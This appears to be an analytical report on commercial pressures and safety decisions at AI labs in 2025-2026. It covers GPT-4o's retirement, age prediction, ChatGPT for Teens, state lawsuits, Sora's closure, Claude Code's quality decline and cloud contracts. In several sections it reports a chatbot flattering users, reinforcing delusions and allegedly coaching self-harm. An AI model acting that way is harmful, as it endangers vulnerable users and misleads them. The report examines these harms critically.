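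After August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimated that 0.15%, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered people less and challenged delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two that October and found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. It was also more capable. According to the technology site VentureBeat, it scored 94.6% on a mathematics competition test on which GPT-4o scored 71%, but some users still preferred GPT-4o's warmer style in blind comparisons.

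Many users protested that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers wanted more time to move their creative work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Free users who missed GPT-4o now had a reason to pay $20 a month for Plus, though OpenAI has never said how many subscriptions the model's return saved or sold. OpenAI also had a practical reason to limit access, because serving a second large model to hundreds of millions of free users would take a great deal of compute. Neither reason concerns safety, since paying users are no less likely to become dependent on a chatbot.

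In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could relax some restrictions. Users could also choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "quirky".

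OpenAI says the feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1, which came out in November, and GPT-5.2 after it. On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.1 did worse on mental health and emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5, though much better than the August one. The results don't prove that the extra warmth was to blame, since a new model can get worse at something for many reasons, but one would expect a decline in these areas if OpenAI were making its model more agreeable again.

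OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. It said it did so because its newer models now had the qualities people had missed and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to OpenAI, companies and schools that had built GPT-4o into custom versions of ChatGPT kept it until April 3.

The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's following. Fortune (2026) estimated that it meant about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million people used ChatGPT each day. The Times put daily users in the hundreds of millions, so the true number may have been several times higher. Only subscribers could choose GPT-4o, so the fair comparison is with them. If roughly one user in twelve pays, as in late 2026, 0.1% of all users is about 1.2% of subscribers.

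Even so, OpenAI had little money at stake. If 100,000 people each paid $20 a month and all of them left, OpenAI would lose $24 million a year, less than 0.1% of its expected revenue for 2026. Keeping a model that featured in wrongful-death lawsuits could easily have cost more. The retirement is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI put safety above revenue, and the company didn't present it that way.

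### Age prediction and the plan for adult content

OpenAI announced parental controls and age prediction in September 2025, shortly after the Raine family sued. Parents could link their account to their child's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and receive alerts in some dangerous situations. Age prediction uses a model to estimate whether a user is under 18 from signs such as the account's age, the times of day they use it and the topics they discuss. iPhone in Canada's *ChatGPT Gets Teen Safety Mode with Age Prediction, Parental Controls* (2025) reported that OpenAI would apply the settings for minors whenever the prediction was uncertain.

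A month later Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had introduced age prediction as a protection for teenagers, but in January 2026 it told users that it had rolled out the system in most markets to support its work on a ChatGPT for adults. That second purpose requires a more accurate system. Age prediction that catches most teenagers is better than none, but it may not be good enough to justify adding explicit material that the teenagers it misses could reach.

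OpenAI delayed the adult mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) calls this the company's third major reversal in a week. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the age system had wrongly classified about 12% of minors as adults, and that there were 100 million underage users a week. At that rate, about 12 million minors would have passed as adults. OpenAI could reduce that number by requiring stronger evidence that a user is an adult, but it would then treat more adults as children, which would annoy them and prevent OpenAI from showing them ads.

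The company said it stopped so that it could study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, as Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports. That reason is sensible, but the questions were just as open when Altman announced the feature. OpenAI's own council of well-being experts had unanimously opposed the plan, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI kept developing the feature until staff and investors objected too. Since some of the people who would have profited from the adult mode wanted to drop it, the company can't have been simply giving up revenue for safety. In September 2026 the adult mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

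### Grok's image tool

Investors were nervous partly because of recent events at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Around the start of 2026, people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and of children, often by replying to photographs on the social network X. In January, after an international outcry, xAI limited the image tool on X to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned creating unlawful images into a premium service.

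The paywall probably did reduce the number of images, since far fewer people could make them, and those who did had given payment details that might identify them. But it didn't protect victims whose harassers had subscriptions, and it let xAI earn money from the feature that had caused the scandal. Within about a week, xAI announced that it would block all users, including subscribers, from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that even after a safety patch, users could still make sexualised images of people without their consent.

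xAI and OpenAI both used a subscription to decide who could have a controversial feature. GPT-4o's risks fell mainly on the people who chose to use it, while Grok's images harmed people who had never agreed to anything, so xAI had much less excuse. OpenAI's decision to drop its adult mode shows that a lab could turn down this kind of product, although OpenAI had the advantage of seeing Grok's scandal first.

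### ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised "stronger built-in safety protections", homework help that guides students through the steps, and new alerts to parents about eating disorders. It also said ChatGPT would not use romantic language with teenagers or encourage them to depend on it. OpenAI said it would automatically move people to this version if they gave their age as 13 to 17 or if its system estimated they were under 18.

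Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, tested ChatGPT on teen accounts that July and early August and repeated the same prompts after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on October 7, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for children. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay. But across more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, the testers got no alerts when they openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of such conversations. ChatGPT also failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it.

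The testers also registered some accounts as adults and then behaved like teenagers. None of these accounts switched to the teen version over many days, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Adult testers may leave different traces from real 13-year-olds, so this test can't measure how often the system misses children in general. But a plain statement of age is about the easiest clue the system could get. Real teenagers who lied about their age when they signed up could lose every protection in the product.

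The institute takes money from the AI industry, including companies whose products it tests, though it says they have no influence on its results. Its strict thresholds also affect the overall rating, which is therefore less informative than the individual failures.

### The states' lawsuits

A week later, on October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had been the first state to sue, in June. The eight states are suing under consumer protection laws, alleging that OpenAI told people ChatGPT was safe and adequately tested while undermining safety for profit. *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also claim OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions,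 gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. The company said that no system can be perfect, that it would add more safeguards, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. OpenAI was defending the product as it stood in October, but Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of the incidents in the complaints may predate ChatGPT for Teens. If so, the new protections are weak evidence about whether OpenAI misled people earlier, although the states doubt that the current version is any safer.

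The complaints are allegations that the states will have to prove. OpenAI's own accounts confirm that it released a sycophantic model after some of its testers had raised doubts, but they give less support to the claim that it made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose. OpenAI says the flattery was an accident, and the Times's reporting suggests that the company saw the warning signs but gave more weight to the usage figures. To show deception, the states would need to compare what OpenAI's managers knew on particular dates with what they were telling the public at the time.

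Lawsuits like these can change a company's commercial incentives. In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by nearly every state. That sum is about half of OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026, though eight states are unlikely to win that much from the company.

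## Sora, Claude's usage limits and scarce computing power

OpenAI saved compute by bringing GPT-4o back only for subscribers, and labs make such choices every day. The chips that answer a free user's question could instead serve a paying customer, run an experiment or help train the next model. In the spring of 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had enough chips for all of these uses. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora. Anthropic limited how much its subscribers could use Claude, then rented a data centre from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops the chatbot Grok.

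### What an hour on a chip is worth

A lab has to order compute long before it knows how much its customers will want. If it orders too little, customers leave for a rival, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much and signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while.

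A lab divides its chips among training, research, free users, subscribers and business customers. Training can wait a few hours, so Anthropic schedules it around the busiest times of day, a source told Axios. But it can't wait for months, because a lab with an outdated model loses customers. A lab that cared only about this month's revenue would serve customers on usage-based pricing first, because each extra request earns money, and give subscribers just enough computing power to stop them cancelling. No lab considers only this month's revenue, because it would then stop training.

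Labs don't publish what they earn per chip-hour, but it can be roughly estimated. According to Windows Central, Forbes estimated that a ten-second Sora video took about 40 minutes of chip time, on chips that rent for just under $2 an hour. OpenAI charged developers $1 for such a video, so it took in about $1.50 per chip-hour, less than the chips cost to rent.

Sora's users spent $367,000 on in-app purchases in January 2026, according to data from the research firm Appfigures cited in ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success*. The app was losing roughly $1 million a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. If chips made up the whole loss, purchases covered about 1% of their cost.

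The closest figure for work that businesses pay for is Sacra's estimate that Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. That spending includes chips that serve no customers. In a rough calculation, the investment research firm 22V Research (2026) assumes that Anthropic sells half its compute to customers. If so, each chip that serves customers would earn twice the average across all its chips.

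| Use of a chip-hour that costs $2 | Approximate revenue |
|---|---|
| Sora app, in-app purchases only | $0.02 |
| Sora videos sold to developers | $1.50 |
| All of Anthropic's compute, averaged | $4.20 |
| Anthropic's compute for customers, if that is half the total | $8.30 |

The Sora app's figure is too low, because some people paid for ChatGPT subscriptions partly to use Sora. OpenAI may also earn less per chip than Anthropic. But the gap is so large that neither correction is likely to close it.

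When paying customers are waiting, an hour of chip time on Sora costs the lab the $8.30 that the chip could have earned elsewhere. Otherwise, if the lab has already paid for the chip, using it costs almost nothing extra, so earning even $1.50 is worthwhile.

### Sora's launch and closing

OpenAI previewed its first Sora model in February 2024 and launched the Sora app at the end of September 2025. People could put themselves into short generated videos and share them, and OpenAI hoped the app would grow into a social network. It reached a million downloads in under five days, faster than ChatGPT had. Daily users peaked at about a million and soon fell by more than half. New downloads dropped 32% in December and another 45% in January.

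Sora's costs were a problem from the start. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* reports that Bill Peebles, who led Sora, wrote on October 30 that the economics were "completely unsustainable". Forbes estimated that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on the videos, which is probably much too high. At $1.30 a video, it implies more than 11 million videos a day, or over 11 for each daily user at the app's peak, when free users could make about five. The Journal's later figure of $1 million a day implies about 770,000 videos, which is easier to believe for an app with fewer than 500,000 daily users.

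In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The deal involved stock warrants (rights to buy shares) and no cash licensing fee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Disney also agreed to become a major customer, building products on OpenAI's models and giving ChatGPT to its staff, a source told TheWrap (*Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*).

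OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it would close Sora. The app shut down on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says developers' access ends on September 24. The Disney partnership ended too, and no money had changed hands, according to a source in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Altman said the companies were still discussing other ways to work together.

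In its public statement, OpenAI cited a need to focus and growing demand for compute. Altman later said, "It's always about compute." A week before the announcement, Fidji Simo had told staff that OpenAI was pausing "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business users, and an internal memo ruled out video in ChatGPT because more important projects needed the compute, according to The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI had already moved Sora's chips to a new model, code-named Spud, that would run its coding and business products.

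Some observers suspected that legal risk played a larger part in Sora's closing. Sora had angered film studios, actors and the families of dead celebrities, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) points out that closing it removed a whole category of copyright and safety risk before OpenAI sold shares to the public. But according to the Journal's account, summarised in Tangermann's *Slopped Out*, OpenAI wanted the chips for coding and business products, and neither legal risk nor expense decided the matter. OpenAI's timetable fits this account better, since it let developers keep generating videos for another six months. OpenAI also didn't present the closing as a response to deepfakes, though that would have sounded better than a shortage of chips.

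A loss of $1 million a day was small for OpenAI, adding up over a year to less than 1% of the $45 billion it expected to burn in 2026. But at $2 an hour per chip, $1 million a day pays for about 21,000 chips running day and night. If OpenAI could earn $8.30 an hour from each chip, they would bring in $1.5 billion a year, more than Disney's entire investment. OpenAI had also just announced $110 billion of new funding, so it could easily do without Disney's money.

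OpenAI needed the business revenue more. It missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026 as Anthropic gained coding and business customers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The search for compute also changed who oversaw safety. On the day OpenAI announced Sora's closing, it told staff that Altman would hand oversight of safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, so that Altman could concentrate on raising money and securing data centres.

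### Anthropic's shortage

Anthropic had the customers that OpenAI wanted but too few chips to serve them. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April, largely because of Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei said revenue and usage had grown at a rate of 80 times a year in the first quarter, when Anthropic had planned for 10. At 80 times a year, demand triples in three months, while at 10 times a year it grows about 1.8 times. If Anthropic had expected steady growth, demand at the end of March was therefore about 70% higher than planned.

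Outages became common. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Anthropic's main services were working about 99.1% of the time, equivalent to almost 80 hours of downtime a year. In late March, Anthropic tightened subscribers' existing usage allowance for each five-hour period on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time (LongYield, 2026, *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis*). OpenAI responded by promising to double its own limits. It had just taken the chips away from Sora, though no source shows that those chips supplied the extra usage.

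Anthropic also looked for ways to charge more or serve fewer people. In what it called a test, it showed about 2% of new customers a price list that removed Claude Code from the $20-a-month Pro plan. It also moved business customers toward paying for what they used, which one analyst thought could triple the bills of the heaviest users. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports both changes. The shortage may also have influenced Anthropic's decision to give its new model, Mythos, only to selected organisations, though the company described the restriction as a security measure.

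### Why Claude Code got worse

In March and April, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and careless. A senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Many suspected that Anthropic was quietly saving compute by making the model think less. OpenAI's revenue chief, who had a commercial interest in criticizing a competitor, encouraged the suspicion in a memo, calling Anthropic's failure to buy enough compute a "strategic misstep".

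Anthropic at first pointed to changes already listed in its public update notes. On April 23 it traced the problems to three changes in a fuller explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Date | Deliberate change | What went wrong | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Lowered the default "reasoning effort" from high to medium | Nothing malfunctioned, but users found the answers worse | April 7 |
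| March 26 | Deleted the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break | A bug deleted it again at every later step | April 10 |
| April 16 | Told the model to keep its replies short | Coding quality fell by 3% on one test | April 20 |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default from high because some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. The company said the lower setting also made subscribers' usage allowances last longer. Users could switch back to high, but most kept the default.

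The March 26 bug was a mistake that left Claude working on tasks without its record of why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic's tests and code reviews missed the bug, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and the company needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic added the April 16 instruction deliberately but did not intend to reduce quality. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between steps and usually 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had found no harm, and Anthropic saw the 3% drop only when it ran a wider set of tests.

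Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models doesn't quite fit the March 4 change, since the company knew from its own tests that medium effort was slightly less intelligent and chose it anyway. It is less clear whether it did so to save compute, but shorter thinking and shorter answers both save compute, which gives a company with overloaded servers an obvious reason to prefer them. The bug, however, probably wasted compute, because its repeated deletions forced Claude to process text again that it would normally have reused. This also explains why some users ran out of allowance so quickly.

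The best evidence against secret rationing is that Anthropic made high effort the default again on April 7, a month before the SpaceX deal, when chips were still scarce. It later set an even higher default for its newest model, Opus 4.7. A company mainly trying to save chips would have kept the lower setting, unless it expected to lose too many customers.

Outside measurements of the decline are hard to use. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, far more than Anthropic found. But his team may have encountered all three faults at once. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for an older Opus model. Nolan cites this as a sign of worse code, but a one-percentage-point difference between two models shows almost nothing about what happened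 in March.

### The SpaceX deal

On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Three months earlier Musk had called Anthropic "evil". According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the company also doubled the five-hour allowance for Claude Code on its Pro, Max, Team and per-seat Enterprise plans that day, ended the peak-hour reduction in Claude Code for Pro and Max subscribers, and let developers send far more requests to its Opus models. Anthropic eased these limits as soon as it had more chips on the way, which is good evidence that they came from a real shortage.

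SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June, for a total of nearly $45 billion over three years. Either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Dividing the monthly fee among 220,000 chips gives almost $8 an hour for each, four times the rate Forbes assumed for Sora. The real hourly price per chip is lower, because the fee also covers chips in a second data centre, Colossus II.

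These terms soon changed. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October prospectus shows two agreements that together cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can still leave with 90 days' notice, but cannot give that notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. At full delivery, three months of payments would exceed half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

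The short notice period reduces Anthropic's risk if demand falls, but it also lets a competitor withdraw much of Anthropic's computing capacity within months. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that SpaceX could leave before the long-term capacity Anthropic has ordered elsewhere is ready. Anthropic might then have to ration Claude again.

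### Whether commitments force launches

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI closed a product and Anthropic restricted one because most of the enormous amount of compute they had planned didn't exist yet. Anthropic's agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, for example, was due to start supplying capacity only in 2027. An analyst explains in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that a lab whose data centres are late has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy more expensive compute elsewhere. Critics of the labs' spending often argue the opposite, that a company which has promised to pay for so much compute has to keep launching products to use it.

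The argument is stronger once a lab has to pay for chips it already has. Suppose it has 20,000 chips and no customers for them. At $2 an hour each, they cost about $350 million a year. If the lab used them all to sell videos to developers at Sora's price, it would earn about $263 million and reduce its loss to $87 million. The product that OpenAI closed during a shortage would then be worth launching, despite its deepfakes and copyright disputes. A manager who wanted to delay it for more safety work would have to justify losing about $5 million a week in revenue.

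A lab with idle chips can also rent them out. *Anthropic will pay xAI $1.25 billion per month for compute* (2026) reports that SpaceX did this in May, telling investors that the Anthropic deal let it "monetize unused compute capacity". SpaceX earned far more by renting to a rival that was short of chips than it would have from a hurried new product. But this works only while somebody else is short of chips. If demand fell across the industry, rents would fall too, and tenants with a 90-day exit could leave when the owner most needed them.

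OpenAI closed Sora in March because it had too few chips. Within five weeks, by late April, missed sales targets had people inside the company worrying about how it would pay for the chips it had ordered. No published evidence shows that either OpenAI or Anthropic has launched a product to use idle chips. The best evidence would be internal figures on unused capacity in the weeks before a launch.

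## OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and Amazon

OpenAI rents much of its compute from Microsoft and Amazon. Both companies also own shares in OpenAI, sell its models to their own cloud customers and build models that compete with it. A cloud company in this position charges rent for its chips, keeps part of the price when it resells a model, and gains as a shareholder if the lab becomes more valuable. But the lab's models can draw customers to another cloud, so the company has a reason to put limits in the contract.

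Those limits affect ordinary buyers, because businesses prefer to buy AI from the cloud company that already holds their data. A bank with its records on Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), would have to approve a second supplier before using a model on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Until April 2026, that bank couldn't get OpenAI's leading models through AWS, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft didn't allow it.

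### Exclusive supply and shared revenue

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Azure became the lab's only cloud provider. OpenAI had almost no revenue then and needed the money and computing power. In return, Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology in its own products and eventually became the only cloud company that could resell the models. According to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, OpenAI also came to pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue. Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling the models.

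In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute in return for a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to offer Microsoft each new order before going elsewhere. OpenAI also couldn't develop products jointly with other companies. GeekWire suggests that these restrictions help explain why OpenAI and Amazon took almost three years to announce a partnership after signing a nondisclosure agreement in May 2023.

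### The clause on artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's rights originally covered only technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the lab had reached it. The stated purpose of this limit was to keep such a powerful technology under the control of OpenAI's nonprofit.

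In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel verified one. But verification would have ended Microsoft's exclusive right to sell access to the models, as well as OpenAI's payments to Microsoft of a fifth of its revenue. That share comes to about $7 billion of OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026, so the two companies had large and opposing financial interests in the scientific question of whether OpenAI had built AGI.

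An amendment in April 2026 removed this conflict by making the payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress. OpenAI had by then given up most of its power to withhold AGI from Microsoft, which suggests that it cared more about being free to raise money and sell elsewhere. But the original clause was a poor safeguard, because few people would have trusted a declaration of AGI that saved OpenAI billions of dollars.

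### The October 2025 restructuring

The panel was part of a larger deal in which Microsoft supported OpenAI's plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal.

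OpenAI (2025) published the main terms, several of which determined what it could sell and where. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software use a model.

| Term | Product decision it affected |
|---|---|
| API products developed with other companies stay on Azure | Blocked an ordinary listing of OpenAI's leading models on AWS |
| Other products may run on any cloud | Allowed OpenAI to build something with Amazon that wasn't an API |
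| US national security customers may use the API on any cloud | Allowed sales to agencies that use AWS |
| OpenAI may release open-weight models that meet certain criteria | Allowed models that anyone can download and run on any cloud |
| Microsoft has no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware | Let OpenAI develop a device without sharing the technology |
| Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with others | Freed Microsoft to compete directly |

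By June 2026, Microsoft was using its new freedom to promote its own frontier models, as Sweezy (2026) describes in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. Within days of the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS that Microsoft could previously have claimed.

### Amazon's investment and the dispute over Frontier

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Amazon announced a much larger partnership. According to BTW Media, Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI was separate from the cloud contract, though some headlines called it a $50 billion cloud deal. OpenAI agreed to add $100 billion over eight years to its existing AWS contract and to use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip (OpenAI, 2026). The companies would also jointly build a product for AI agents and develop custom models for Amazon's consumer services. AWS became the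 only outside cloud company that could sell Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that run teams of agents.

The joint product relied on a distinction between "stateless" and "stateful" services. With a stateless API, a program sends a prompt and gets a reply, and the connection ends. A stateful service keeps the context, so an agent handling an insurance claim can resume next week where it stopped today. Microsoft had exclusive rights to the stateless API, and OpenAI and Amazon announced a "Stateful Runtime Environment". The product had a technical purpose, since agents need memory, but the contract probably explains why the partners began with it when many AWS customers just wanted access to the models.

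In a joint statement with Microsoft on the same day, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that even stateless calls arising from the Amazon partnership would run on Azure, and that Frontier would stay there. That is hard to reconcile with the Amazon announcement, which listed Frontier among the uses of the Trainium chips. In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action (cited in Reuters, *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal*, 2026). "We will sue them if they breach it," a person familiar with Microsoft's position said of the contract (quoted in Slashdot, *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal*, 2026). Microsoft never sued, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

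Amazon agreed to pay $15 billion for OpenAI shares by the end of March, and could buy another $35 billion of shares whenever it liked. It would have to buy them if OpenAI listed on the stock market or reached a milestone that Amazon blacked out in its public filing. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) recounts an earlier report by The Information that the milestone might be AGI. Altman seemed to deny this when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," but his answer doesn't settle the question because it doesn't rule out a payment that AGI would trigger.

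Amazon had finished paying its $50 billion investment in OpenAI by early August, with instalments of $13.7 billion and $21.3 billion, according to Drecksler (2026) in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*. OpenAI hadn't listed its shares, and Amazon didn't name a milestone that OpenAI had reached. Amazon was free to pay early, so the payments don't show that OpenAI reached one.

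### The April 2026 amendment

OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that it could now sell all its products through any cloud provider. The next day Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, began offering OpenAI's latest models, its coding tool Codex and a service for running agents, all in limited preview (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)*, 2026).

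OpenAI said the amendment was meant to provide flexibility, certainty and a simpler partnership, but the commercial reason was access to Amazon's customers. The timing is strong evidence of that motive, because selling the models on Bedrock two days earlier would have broken the exclusivity that OpenAI had confirmed in February. The remaining $35 billion of Amazon's planned investment may also have been at risk. GeekWire found that Amazon's commitment to invest it would end if OpenAI's collaboration agreement with Amazon ended. That agreement is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a court victory for Microsoft would have ended it.

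Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earns from selling them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI will still pay Microsoft a 20% revenue share until 2030, up to an undisclosed total.

Suppose a business spends $100 on an OpenAI model. If it buys directly from OpenAI, OpenAI owes Microsoft $20 and keeps $80. If it buys through AWS and Amazon passes on $70, OpenAI owes Microsoft $14 and keeps $56, assuming Microsoft's 20% share applies to what OpenAI receives. In both cases, OpenAI must pay for compute out of what it keeps. If the business buys the model from Microsoft on Azure, OpenAI gets no share of the sale. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to steer Azure customers toward its own sales team or AWS, although Microsoft earns something whichever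 they choose.

Microsoft also kept the right to have OpenAI's products launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. OpenAI hasn't said how long this head start lasts. A short one would make little difference, but a delay of several months could lead AWS customers to choose Claude, which they can already buy through AWS.

### Following $15 billion

Critics call arrangements like these circular financing, because a supplier gives its customer money that the customer then spends with the supplier. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* makes this objection to Microsoft's accounts, in which OpenAI made up about 70% of AI sales. It argues that part of that revenue is Microsoft's own capital coming back.

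Amazon's first $15 billion investment in OpenAI could return to Amazon as revenue. If OpenAI spent it all on AWS, it would cover about 14 months of the new $100 billion commitment, at an average of $12.5 billion a year. Amazon would report $15 billion of cloud revenue and, if the chips, buildings and electricity cost it $10 billion, a $5 billion profit. It would have $10 billion less in cash and own $15 billion of OpenAI shares, so it would in effect have bought the shares at a discount by supplying computing power. If OpenAI's value later rose, Amazon could record a further gain, as it did with Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025, when a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on its stake contributed to a net income of $21.2 billion, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*.

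OpenAI gets real computing power and Amazon gets real shares, but the $15 billion of revenue is poor evidence of demand for AI, because none of it came from ChatGPT users. Amazon's investment of at most $50 billion can also cover only part of the $138 billion OpenAI has promised to spend under its two AWS contracts. At least $88 billion must come from OpenAI's customers, its other investors or lenders.

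The simple version of the objection doesn't fit Microsoft's numbers. By June 2026, Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it promised OpenAI, and it earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in that financial year alone, according to figures techstock01 lists in *Microsoft: Cloud and AI revenue accelerating*. Most of that $24.1 billion must have come from somewhere other than Microsoft's investment. But Microsoft also finances OpenAI by letting it pay later. OpenAI owed it $6 billion at the end of the year, about three months of purchases.

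OpenAI brought Microsoft another $10 billion of revenue between July and September, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. OpenAI's own revenue in those three months was also about $10 billion, only enough to cover Microsoft's bill, so other investors had to fund the rest of the company. Amazon's final $21.3 billion alone exceeded OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI now depends partly on Amazon's willingness to invest.

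The main danger is that if investors stopped funding OpenAI, Microsoft could lose its largest AI customer, much of the value of its stake and some of the money it was owed, all at once. This risk gives the suppliers a reason to want OpenAI to keep growing quickly. No published evidence shows that Microsoft or Amazon has used its position to hurry a launch, but neither would gain much financially from a long pause for safety testing.

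### Anthropic's suppliers

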